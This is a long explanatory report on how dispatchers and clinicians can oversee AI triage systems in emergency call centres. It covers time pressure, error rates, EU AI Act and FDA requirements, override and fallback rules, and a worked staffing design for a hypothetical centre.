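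Explanations could help staff tell good alerts from bad ones, but they take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 30-word explanation takes seven and a half seconds, and the dispatcher in the cardiac arrest example had only three. Reading an explanation also may not improve the decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy did not meaningfully change, and people took much longer when the explanation was written to be extremely persuasive.

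An explanation is more useful if it points to something staff can check at a glance, such as the caller's words "he's making a snoring noise" highlighted in the transcript. But even that may not be enough, since hurried participants in the alien puzzles followed 59% of the bad advice even though the explanations named a symptom they could easily verify.

A short, rehearsed response, such as asking again about breathing in the same words each time, may hold up better under pressure. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case.

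### Two people and a country's emergency calls

The Welsh air ambulance service has a few seconds to check each call. Its specialist teams bring intensive care skills and equipment to patients anywhere in Wales. In the control room, a critical care clinician and an allocator look through nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send teams to about 15. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call, whether or not they send a team.

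For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent more than 50 hours watching this work and about 50 more in meetings and discussions, then recorded how the pair interacted over 22 hours of day and night shifts. Three of the five authors work for the service. The paper divides the work into three decisions.

| Decision | What staff can use | Share of calls that get this far |
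|---|---|---|
| Open the call? | One line with the time, place, approximate age, dispatch code and a few words of free text | All |
| Seek information from the scene? | The call-taker's notes and the caller's answers | Over half |
| Send a team? | The live call, a crew or bystander at the scene, sometimes video | Under 2% |

The clinician can open a call with one click. If the notes look worrying, the clinician can listen to the live call and type questions for the call-taker to ask, or ring the scene afterwards. Before sending a team, the clinician also has to consider which teams are free, how far away they are and whether a helicopter can fly. Staff may revisit any of these decisions when a patient gets worse or a crew reports back.

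A new call arrives every 43 seconds on average. If staff opened 1,000 calls a day and spent a full minute on each, they would use about 17 of the 48 staff-hours available. That average workload looks manageable, but the work comes in bursts. The pair spoke to each other or someone else about once every two minutes, and once a team is out, the pair also have to coordinate its work and warn the hospital. When both are busy with this, nobody watches the list for between a few minutes and more than half an hour. They come back to a list of 100 calls on a quiet day or 250 on a busy one, and fewer than 50 fit on the screen.

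Wilson and colleagues concluded that AI would help most with the first decision, whether to open a call. They plan to put a simple score beside each call in the existing list, where staff can glance at it without being interrupted. The information for this decision is already stored as text in a single system. Helping to decide whether to send a team would require audio, weather reports and current information about crews and hospitals, much of which exists only on paper or in the staff's heads.

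Mistakes also take less time to correct at this point. If a high score is wrong, staff have wasted a click and a quick read, whereas a wrong suggestion to ring the scene would waste a conversation. Clinicians could review a few disagreements with the score on every shift, which would give feedback to improve the model. The same review would take too long for the later decisions.

The staff strongly preferred to limit AI to the early part of the work. They said a colleague could explain a judgement very briefly when asked, but they expected an algorithm's reasons to be long and hard to question. They also doubted that an algorithm could follow up an ambiguous sound. A clinician who hears a baby crying during a call about a choking child will immediately ask whether that baby is the patient.

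These doubts concern systems that staff had imagined but not used, and newer models may answer short questions well enough to overcome some of them. The argument from the consequences of mistakes is stronger, but it covers only scores that are too high. A patient whose call nobody opens loses the chance of specialist care, just like one whom the clinician rejects at the end. The single line can also mislead. If a heavy object knocks someone over and lands on them, the call-taker may code a fall, and the questions that follow will miss the crushing injury. A low score could then give staff a reason not to open a call they would have opened on a quiet day.

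The service has already tried letting call-takers flag calls that they thought would interest the specialists. The call-takers flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones. The specialists got extra work and no benefit, and the service removed the flag.

Even a good model would work poorly as an alarm here because suitable calls are so rare. Suppose 15 of 2,000 daily calls need a team, and a model has 90% sensitivity and specificity. It would flag about 212 calls, one every seven minutes, and only 13 or 14 of the flags would be right. The same model could be much more useful for sorting the list. Someone returning to 250 calls after half an hour could start with the 27 or so that scored highest, which would contain about 90% of the suitable ones. Staff would still have to check the rest when they had time.

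### Which calls can wait for a second look?

A service can create time for checking by holding calls that are unlikely to need an ambulance quickly. In the American data from Levy and colleagues, the 8% of responses that medical directors considered safe to hold come to about 20 calls a day for each ambulance system. A nurse who spent ten minutes on each would need a little over three hours a day.

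Some of these calls are emergencies. The directors' definition allowed just under 1% of patients to need time-critical treatment from the crew. At 20 calls a day, that could mean one such patient every five days. The nurse's main task would be to find that patient before the delay did harm.

Holding every call at the two lowest levels, Omega and Alpha, would not be safe, because ten combinations of complaint and level at those levels met the directors' definition of unsafe. Among patients with hospital data, 20.8% of those with heart problems coded Alpha had a time-critical outcome, as did 10.2% of those who had fainted or nearly fainted.

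"Safe" is a prediction here, because Levy and colleagues did not delay any ambulances to test it. They had hospital outcomes for only about a third of the responses, all involving patients taken to hospital by ambulance. Some individual results rest on very few people. The 17.6% for the mildest allergic reactions comes from 13 of about 74 patients.

For some calls, a service can save time by sending a less specialised crew straight away. Levy and colleagues found 12 combinations in which basic ambulance crews could have provided at least 75% of the time-critical treatment. In one of these, bleeding at Bravo level, crews gave time-critical treatment to 2,003 patients, and a basic crew could have given it to 1,644 of them. If the nearest basic crew goes at once, the dispatcher gains a few minutes to find out whether the patient needs an advanced one.

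### What a second assessment changes

In England, people who ring NHS 111, the advice line for problems that are not obvious emergencies, first answer scripted questions from a call operator with no clinical training. About half of the calls then go to a clinician for a second assessment. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) analysed roughly 200,000 of these second assessments, all by nurses using the same software, and could compare the urgency before and after the nurse's assessment for 98,946 calls.

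Nurses lowered the urgency of 74% of these calls, raised it for 12%, including the 2% of all calls that became emergencies, and left the rest unchanged. Among the 36,424 callers told at the first assessment to get care within an hour, nurses lowered the urgency for 92% and advised 17% to look after themselves. They decided that 9% of callers with a 24-hour limit needed care within two hours. They were most likely to upgrade calls about chest pain or breathlessness.

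If the nurses were right, the second assessment avoided a great many urgent appointments and, in about one of every eight calls, found a patient whose urgency had been rated too low. But Sexton and colleagues had no data on what happened to the patients, so they could not tell which changes were right. They also had to match the urgency levels of two different software systems by hand, which may have created some of the changes.

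The urgency level a caller was given depended heavily on which nurse rang back, so the nurses can't all have been right. After adjusting for symptoms, age and other factors, Sexton and colleagues compared nurses near the top and bottom of the range, leaving out the most extreme 5%. The odds of choosing an urgent level (care within six hours) differed by a factor of 55. The median nurse chose an urgent level for 55% of callers, so this corresponds to a range of roughly 14% to 90%. For upgrades, the odds differed by a factor of 5, which corresponds to a range of about 5% to 21% of calls.

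A second assessment also uses some of the patient's time. If the first assessment sets a one-hour limit and the nurse rings after 40 minutes, a patient the nurse upgrades to an emergency has already lost 40 minutes. For the 12% whose urgency rose, a prompt call back may have mattered as much as a thorough one.

Swedish dispatchers can bring in a nurse during an emergency call. They send a request, and the first available nurse at any centre in the country joins the call or advises by chat, then takes responsibility for the call's priority. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* compared 1,158 calls that involved a nurse with the dispatcher-only calls described earlier, again using the ambulance crew's assessment as the standard.

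| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Same priority as the crew | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Overtriage | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Undertriage | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the top priority | 67.3% | 84.8% |
| Lowest priority, but the crew found an urgent patient | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The two groups of calls were very different, which may be why nurses seem to have made triage less safe on these figures. Dispatchers decided when to ask a nurse for help, with no set criteria. They had little reason to consult one about a patient who was obviously dying, so the urgent patients nurses dealt with were probably harder to recognise. The study also covered only calls that ended with an ambulance, so it left out those where a nurse correctly decided that the caller didn't need one.

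The low sensitivity is still a concern. Crews judged 33% of the patients in the nurses' calls urgent, but the nurses gave the top priority to only 20% of those calls. A nurse who joins a call because the dispatcher is unsure may expect a minor problem and need strong evidence to think otherwise.

Relying on dispatchers to ask for help also misses patients whose urgency they have confidently underestimated. To find those patients, a service would have to send nurses a share of the low-priority calls that nobody doubted.

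## What do laws require of the person overseeing triage AI?

The main laws on triage AI put few duties on the dispatcher or nurse who oversees it and don't specify how many seconds that person should have. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but its requirements apply to the system's developer (the "provider") and the ambulance service or hospital that uses it (the "deployer"). In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice.

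### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act permits "high-risk" systems only under strict conditions. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes point 5 of Annex III, which places in this category AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or prioritizes their dispatch, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

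The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this entry to examples. Software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and alerts the call-taker is high-risk, so the Copenhagen alarm would be too. So is software that picks out life-threatening calls from those still waiting for an answer, even if a person decides what to do about them. Software that only transcribes a panicked caller and picks out keywords falls outside the entry, because it doesn't evaluate the call. The distinction is a fine one, since a tool that picked out the word "snoring" and one that raised an alert because of that word might lead the dispatcher to the same decision, but only the second would be high-risk.

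A high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added. Under the draft, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the person's role can help show that a system qualifies. For example, a display that shows a commander where casualties are and how warm they are is exempt as long as it doesn't assess who should go first.

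*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft was open for comment until 23 June 2026 and covers only classification. Guidance on what providers and deployers must do is to follow.

### The five demands of Article 14

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

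Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for faults. In Copenhagen, dispatchers would have needed to know that most alerts were false and that the model often missed a cardiac arrest when the caller described some other condition. They would also have needed to know when the model was not running, which the screen did not show.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness is also a modest goal. Participants in the face-matching experiment knew how often the system was right, yet those who had been guessing switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as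 when it was right. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat in the Swedish ranking trial. Training that warned only about over-reliance could make that mistake more common.

The third demand is that overseers can interpret the output correctly. Swedish dispatchers followed red and orange recommendations almost equally often, although red meant the model was more confident. A provider could test before launch whether staff understand such color codes as intended.

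Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A service that bought an AI system and banned all overrides, as many American centres apparently do with ProQA, would struggle to meet this requirement. It is less clear whether a service could ban only downgrades. The wording covers changes in both directions, but the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" may allow some limits.

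Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". An alarm can go quiet while the dispatcher continues the protocol, but software that orders a queue needs a fallback, such as the protocol's own priorities, so that nobody is dropped from the list when it stops.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and report the problem. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for studying rare errors. In the Copenhagen trial, the model was right and the dispatcher wrong in 54 calls over 16 months, or about 20 in six months.

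With some exceptions, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for triage, where waiting for a second person could harm the patient.

### When the duties start

Triage services don't have to meet these requirements yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late.

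| Triage AI | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under the rules for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| In use or on sale before the relevant date, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| In use or on sale before the relevant date, other users | Only if its design changes significantly |

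The second row may cover much hospital triage software. The Commission's example of an emergency department system under Annex III prioritises patients without any clinical assessment. A tool like TriageGO, which estimates a patient's chance of needing critical care, would probably count as a medical device. It would then fall under the product rules if EU law also required an outside body to assess it.

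Under the third row, old systems could stay in use for years without meeting the new requirements. If Copenhagen's ambulance service counts as a public authority and the design of its alarm doesn't change significantly, the service has until August 2030 to comply, almost ten years after it began using the system. Providers may also keep selling an old model to new customers without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same.

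Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The amended AI Act calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

A duty concerning training already applies, although the July amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

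### When American law counts on the clinician

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists the conditions. Among other things, the software must support a healthcare professional, who must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

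The reasoning appears to be that a clinician who can see why the software recommends something, and has time to think about it, can protect the patient from a bad recommendation. Otherwise, the patient depends on the software, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

Time pressure counts against an exemption. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that supported time-critical decisions failed the condition on the kind of recommendation it gives. The January 2026 guidance instead addresses time pressure under the condition on independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach has not changed and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

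The term covers more than just the first minute of a call. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* cites one of the FDA's examples of a device, software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. On that reading, a cardiac arrest alarm would almost certainly be a device, and software that ranks waiting patients probably would be too. If the call-taker isn't a healthcare professional, the exemption fails for that reason alone.

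A vendor couldn't easily avoid device classification by displaying the software's reasons. In the earlier example of a cardiac arrest alert, the dispatcher had too little time to read even a short explanation. Still, the guidance isn't binding, and classifying software as a device brings it under FDA oversight without banning it or specifying what the dispatcher should check.

The EU Act does not govern ambulance services in England. The English rules for holding category 2 calls, described earlier, apply to dispatch codes in general, not just to AI. Unlike Article 14, they set how many minutes a clinician has to step in and what happens to the patient when that time runs out.

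### One 60-second decision

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has fainted. After 45 seconds, an AI system proposes a low priority, and the dispatcher has to accept or change it by the 60-second mark. Noticing the proposal, reading it and clicking take about 5 seconds, which leaves 10 for one short question, such as whether the husband is talking normally now.

| Demand | During the call | Before the call | After the call |
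|---|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and spot faults | Recall a known weakness | Teach staff the system's real error rates | Compare recommendations with outcomes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Ask the one question | Practise with wrong recommendations | Check how often staff accept bad advice |
| Interpret the output | Read the priority and a few words of explanation | Test the display on staff | Ask staff what they took it to mean |
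| Override | One click | Build the control and give permission to use it | Review the reason |
| Stop the system | Ignore it for this patient | Prepare a fallback and put someone in charge of it | Decide whether to suspend the system |
| Assign competent people | – | Recruit, train and staff the shift | Correct gaps in training |

Of these, only the override has to work fully within the call. The wording of Article 14 fits this division, since it requires that people can oversee the system while it is "in use", which could mean over months, but can override it "in any particular situation". This is an interpretation, and the Commission's guidelines could be stricter.

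Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, but it doesn't specify when or how. Reading out a five-second notice would use half the dispatcher's spare time and inform the wife but not the patient. A service would do better to inform the public in advance, if regulators accept that as enough.

### Does a nominal check only shift the blame?

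Critics of human oversight worry that it can make a system look safer than it is. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who said too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

Under time pressure, the person overseeing the AI may also get the blame for its errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of them are dangerously low. Dispatchers have time to check one call in ten properly, and a proper check finds half of the errors, so they will catch one of the 20. For the other 19, a named dispatcher will be on record as having accepted the recommendation. If a patient dies, the provider can say that the dispatcher was able to override the system, and the service can blame the dispatcher, although neither gave the dispatcher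 a realistic chance of noticing the error.

A legal power to override the AI forces providers and services to do work they might otherwise skip. Someone has to build the override control, make the output readable in a few seconds and plan for the system being switched off, and the service has to give staff the authority to disagree. The power also lets staff correct obvious mistakes that need no investigation, such as a cardiac arrest alert when the dispatcher can hear the patient talking.

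Both legal systems also give vendors less reason to add a nominal human check. In the EU, a provider can't escape the high-risk rules just by requiring a person to approve each recommendation. Under Article 14, oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, so a dispatcher's review can't replace an accurate model. In the US, a vendor can't count on an exemption if the clinician has no time to carry out the promised review.

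The reply is convincing about design but weaker about safety, because Articles 14 and 26 list what overseers must be able to do but don't specify how many errors they must catch. A service could satisfy much of this on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which would at least show whether anyone uses the power to override the AI.

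A better test is to play staff simulated calls at the speed of a real shift, with some of the AI's recommendations wrong, and count how many of the errors they correct in time. If they catch one in 20, the service shouldn't rely on dispatchers to catch the AI's errors. The result would also help a dispatcher accused of missing an error, because it would show whether colleagues with the same training and the same few seconds would have caught it.

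## Who should be able to overrule what, and what happens if nobody responds?

If staff have time to catch only some of an AI system's errors, a service must decide which ones they may correct alone, which need a colleague, and what happens to patients whose cases nobody reaches. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes setting similar rules in advance for power grids, buildings and traffic lights, covering who may override the automation, on what evidence, and what safe state it returns to. In the paper's traffic simulation, overrides cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 seconds to 56 but added 6 seconds to the average vehicle's delay. Triage overrides often involve a similar trade-off, because moving one patient up can make another wait.

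### Raising and lowering a priority

NHS England's rules already make it easier for staff to raise a patient's priority than to lower it. A clinician or control-room manager can raise it if the patient has waited too long or the case has some other complication. To lower it, staff must reassess the patient with the approved triage tool and get a less urgent result. ProQA is stricter and has no downward override.

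One person should arguably be able to raise a priority without delay, because a colleague who didn't hear the call would have little to add while the patient waited. However, some staff show no visible skill in choosing which patients to upgrade, as may have been true of the Oslo operators. A supervisor can still limit the harm by monitoring the total number of upgrades.

Recording a reason for a downgrade takes only a few seconds. Taiwanese nurses had to give one and chose their downgrades well, but they could see the children they were triaging. A call-taker can't see the patient, so having a second person check a downgrade is more useful in telephone triage.

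A second person also takes time and can weaken the sense of responsibility, because each may assume that the other has checked. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) identified this risk in a worked example where two people shared oversight of a hiring AI. The second person should therefore ring the patient or listen to the recording, not just approve a colleague's reason. The check must also be quick, or staff will go back to changing answers, as some NHS Direct nurses did where their site prohibited downgrades.

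Downgrades by an AI system need at least as much checking. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that Seattle's fire department had been using AI to help triage and divert calls without the public knowing. If diverting a call means no ambulance comes, it is the most drastic downgrade possible.

### Sending first and reviewing on the way

A service can act on a high-priority recommendation at once and review it while the ambulance is on its way. The South East Coast Ambulance Service's *C2 Segmentation Training* (2025) tells dispatchers to send any available ambulance to a category 2 call even if a clinician has not reviewed it yet. The review can continue until the crew arrives, but a clinician who wants to recall the ambulance has to discuss it with the dispatcher.

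This protects the patient from a slow review, but it causes journeys that a short delay would have avoided. To reduce these journeys, a policy described by NHS England (2017) gave call handlers more time to assess all but the most immediately life-threatening calls before sending anyone. The current five-minute hold on some category 2 calls has a similar purpose.

HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* reported that a pilot of clinician review cut ambulance journeys by 4%, with no adverse incidents. The West Midlands service delayed some ambulances by up to 23 minutes so that clinicians could review the calls. London and two other services reviewed about 40% of category 2 calls but sent ambulances as usual. According to The Independent, clinicians in the London and West Midlands trials advised nearly half of the people they called back to use something other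 than an ambulance.

Half of 40% would be 20% of category 2 calls, far more than the 4% saving. The gap may be because ambulances had often set off before the clinician rang, or because the 4% covers journeys in every category. The lack of adverse incidents is only weak reassurance, because potentially preventable deaths were so rare in the Danish audit that a pilot could easily miss them.

Holding a call for review delays the patient only when an ambulance is free, because otherwise the patient would be waiting anyway. When many are free, sending one still leaves others for more urgent calls. The decision is harder when only one is free, because holding it keeps it available for a cardiac arrest that may never come, but makes a patient who may need it now wait. A service can reduce this problem by sending the ambulance and redirecting it if a more urgent call arrives. NHS England's *2026/27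 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) requires services to be able to do this quickly.

### Dividing the work by confidence

The model could also decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to staff, who would then have more time for each one. The Swedish ranking trial supports this, because nearly all the harm from rejecting the ranking came from cases where the model was confident.

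A service should measure a model's confidence by how far its estimate is from the threshold for treating a caller as urgent. If the threshold is 3%, estimates of 0.1% and 60% both make the decision clear, while 2% and 5% make it close. An estimate of exactly 3% makes the decision as close as possible, even though it implies a 97% chance that the caller can wait.

Even a clear estimate can be wrong. *CRS-Triage* (2026) notes that accurate models can be overconfident when information is missing, and that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty may not show which of its answers are wrong. For example, a model may be overconfident if a caller never mentions that the patient is struggling to breathe. Staff might not notice the error, since Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people who passively monitor automation detect its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves.

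A model with high confidence could therefore raise a call's priority by itself but should not lower it. Calls with missing information should also go to a person, whatever the model's estimate. *TRIDENT* (2025) proposes something like this for callers with Caribbean accents. If the software has trouble transcribing a call and the caller sounds distressed, a dispatcher sees that call early. Callers who describe something urgent don't wait longer because they sound calm.

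This arrangement assumes that someone is free to take the uncertain cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) considers systems that use a default ranking, rather than a person, when the model abstains. In triage, the obvious fallback is the priority the protocol assigns.

### Correcting an answer, or the result

Suppose Mrs Hall's daughter says her mother can speak normally, but the call-taker hears gasping. The call-taker could override the code or correct the answer about speaking. Correcting the answer lets the model recalculate with all its other inputs, and a later ranking will also use the correction.

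An honest correction looks the same as a workaround in the records. The software could avoid this by storing both answers with their sources, such as "caller says no" and "call-taker heard gasping". Staff would then correct any fact that is wrong, and override the priority if it is wrong even though the facts are right. A service that allowed only corrections would push staff to invent answers whenever the software had no field for what they knew.

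A free-text field lets call-takers record facts the questions don't cover, such as the headache patient's unusual condition. Li et al. (2026) found that dispatchers' free-text notes contained clinically relevant information about early risk in patients with suspected heart and lung emergencies, though their models still need testing elsewhere. But typing a ten-word note at 40 words a minute takes 15 seconds, a quarter of a one-minute call. A note also does nothing if nobody reads it and the model can't use it, so the field needs a button marked "not covered by the questions" that sends the note to a clinician. If the fact clearly indicates danger, the call-taker should raise the priority first and type afterwards.

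### What should happen when nobody responds

The default action, taken when nobody responds, needs its own rule because on a busy night it may determine the outcome of more cases than staff do. These defaults would suit a service with some spare ambulances.

| AI job | Nobody responds | The system is down | Calls exceed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a cardiac arrest | Send an ambulance after 10 seconds and keep the alert on the screen | Show that the alarm is off and rely on the protocol's opening questions | Divert unanswered calls to another centre |
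| Assign a level | Use the higher of the protocol's and the model's levels | Use the protocol's level, on paper if necessary | Keep the level and order patients within it by risk |
| Rank a queue | Send the ambulance to the model's first choice | Go by protocol level, then time waited | Keep the ranking and ring patients who have waited too long |

A service with few ambulances might alert a supervisor to a possible cardiac arrest instead of automatically sending an ambulance. Even if it sends an ambulance, someone still needs to coach the caller through chest compressions.

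English rules similarly default to a higher category when no clinician responds. A category 5 patient usually needs only advice or another service, but if no clinician rings back and an ambulance goes instead, the incident counts as category 3, two levels higher. NHS England also tells staff to raise the category and send someone when a service has held a minor case overnight and the patient doesn't answer the morning call.

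When patients are queued for an ambulance and no dispatcher responds, the worst default is to leave the ambulance idle. Sending it to the Swedish model's first choice is a reasonable default, because the model picked the patient with the highest NEWS more often than dispatchers did without it.

Staff can use a fallback only if they know the system is down, which Copenhagen's screens did not show. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the skills needed to oversee it, so a centre should also have staff practise by sometimes running part of a shift without it.

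Call-takers, clinicians and ambulances can run out independently, so SECAmb's *Surge Management Plan* (2025) has separate procedures for call handling, dispatch and clinical review. Unanswered calls are especially dangerous because nobody knows what is wrong with the patient.

A default such as sending an ambulance whenever nobody responds can be safe for one patient but unsafe for others in the queue. Staff mostly fail to respond when they are busy, which is usually when ambulances are short too, so the default operates most often when it does most harm to other patients. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* describes the same problem when many people are injured at once, since overtriage can use up resources that would have helped others more.

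### What two oversight frameworks add

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and having the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. A service can use these goals to check what level of oversight it is promising. A dispatcher with three seconds can carry on without a failed alarm but can't reliably tell whether an alert is wrong, while a clinician with five minutes has a much better chance of doing so.

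The framework also separates real-time oversight from work on the system as a whole and from checks on legal compliance. In its air traffic control example, which is the most useful for triage, controllers can override the AI immediately, while supervisors watch the workload across sectors and split or merge sectors. A dispatch centre could divide the work the same way, with dispatchers handling single calls and a supervisor watching the whole queue. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to four fields to see whether it was practical, but did not test whether it prevented harm.

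Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started by re-marking every answer themselves, then found this inefficient and frustrating. When they designed their own screens, all four groups clustered or sorted the answers to focus on the important ones, and two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers.

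For triage, this suggests showing staff the cases that need attention instead of asking them to approve every recommendation. But without an "accept" button, the records won't show whether anyone looked at a case, so the default has to be safe even if nobody did. One group also preferred to have the AI reassess an answer rather than change the mark themselves. That resembles correcting an input, but it would be too slow as the only way to stop a dangerous downgrade. The participants were 12 people marking tests, and their mistakes could not harm a patient, so the study can't establish which screen would work best in a control room.

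### A design for 400 calls a day

A hypothetical dispatch centre takes 240 calls on its 12-hour day shift and 160 at night. Each day, 40 callers are urgent, meaning a delay would harm them. The protocol gives high priority to 120 callers, 30 of them urgent, and low priority to the other 280, 10 of them urgent.

After the protocol returns a code, an AI model uses the answers, notes and transcript to estimate how likely the call is to be urgent. The protocol's opening questions still identify cardiac arrests, and the model can't lower the priority of those calls.

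The managers judge undertriage to be nine times as bad as overtriage, so the model raises any low-priority call with more than an estimated 10% chance of being an emergency. They have to choose this figure themselves, because a language model will make some trade-off even if nobody specifies one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that several model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default, with false-alarm rates from 12% to 28%. ChatGPT Health's default was near the extreme that saves resources. Capable models could follow a different trade-off when instructed to.

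Suppose the model raises the priority of 20 calls a day, and 5 of them are urgent. If missing an urgent patient is nine times as bad as an unnecessary upgrade, finding those 5 patients justifies up to 45 unnecessary upgrades, and the centre makes only 15. The model also suggests lowering the priority of 25 calls that it estimates have a less than 1% chance of being urgent. If the estimates are right, fewer than one of these patients every four days will be urgent. The limit is 1% because the clinician wouldn't have time to review the calls between 1% and 10% as well.

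| Situation | Who sees it | Time for review | Who decides | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises a call | Call-taker, dispatcher and clinician | Until the ambulance arrives | Clinician can lower it again | The ambulance continues |
| Model suggests lowering a call | Clinician | 5 minutes, or until an ambulance is free | Clinician, after ringing the patient | The call stays high |
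| Call-taker raises a call | Dispatcher | No review beforehand | Call-taker alone | The higher priority applies at once |
| Call-taker wants to lower a call | Clinician | 5 minutes, or until an ambulance is free | Clinician, after hearing the recording | The call stays high |
| Protocol and model both say low | Dispatcher, and clinician for a random sample | 10 minutes for the sample | Either can raise it | The patient stays in the queue |

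Call-takers don't see suggestions to lower a call's priority, because a hurried person might just follow them. When the model raises the priority, the screen shows the new level and the caller's words that contributed most to the change. The call-taker doesn't have to click anything and can use the time to ask another question.

One clinician does the reviews on each shift.

| Review | Minutes each | Day shift | Night shift |
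|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the model raised | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Calls the model suggests lowering | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Call-takers' requests to lower | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Random low-priority calls | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Total reviews | | 42 | 28 |
| Total time | | 3.7 hours | 2.5 hours |

The clinician spends only 31% of the day shift on reviews. The spare time is necessary so that the clinician can start urgent reviews within minutes.

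Suppose call-takers raise another 10 calls a day and the clinician lowers 25 non-urgent calls in total. The centre then has 125 high-priority calls instead of 120, and at least 5 more urgent patients get high priority.

### When the calls double

If the day shift takes 480 calls instead of 240, the clinician has 84 reviews, which fill 62% of the shift. If reviews arrive at random and the clinician takes them in order, the average wait before a review starts rises from 1.4 minutes to 4.9. Many suggestions to lower a call's priority will therefore expire before the clinician decides on them. Those patients keep their high priority, which is safe for them but frees no ambulances when the centre most needs them.

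The ambulances are a bigger problem. The centre has 28 on the day shift, and each job takes 90 minutes, so they can do 224 jobs per shift. On an ordinary day shift, 75 high-priority and 100 low-priority patients need an ambulance. In the surge, these numbers double to 150 and 200. If high-priority patients go first, the ambulances can reach all 150 of them and 74 of the low-priority patients, leaving 126 still waiting at the end of the shift.

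Suppose the centre also has a rule that gives high priority to anyone who has waited an hour. NHS England allows services to automate such upgrades. In the surge, the rule could add all 126 to the high-priority list, making 276 patients for 224 jobs. About 28% of the original high-priority patients are urgent, but only about 2% of those the rule adds are. If dispatchers treat everyone on the list alike, about 8 urgent patients will still be waiting at the end of the shift, compared with about 2 without the rule.

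A long wait should therefore trigger a call back, and the clinician should raise the priority only if the patient has got worse or doesn't answer. Ringing 126 patients for five minutes each takes 10.5 hours. Even without the random checks, the clinician would then have about 17 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. With a second clinician, the work would take up a manageable 70% of their combined time. If nobody else is available, the clinician can ring at most 67 of the 126 patients and should start with those at highest estimated risk.

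Dispatchers also need to order the high-priority patients by risk. A patient whom the model raised to high priority with an estimated risk of 12% should wait behind one at 60%.

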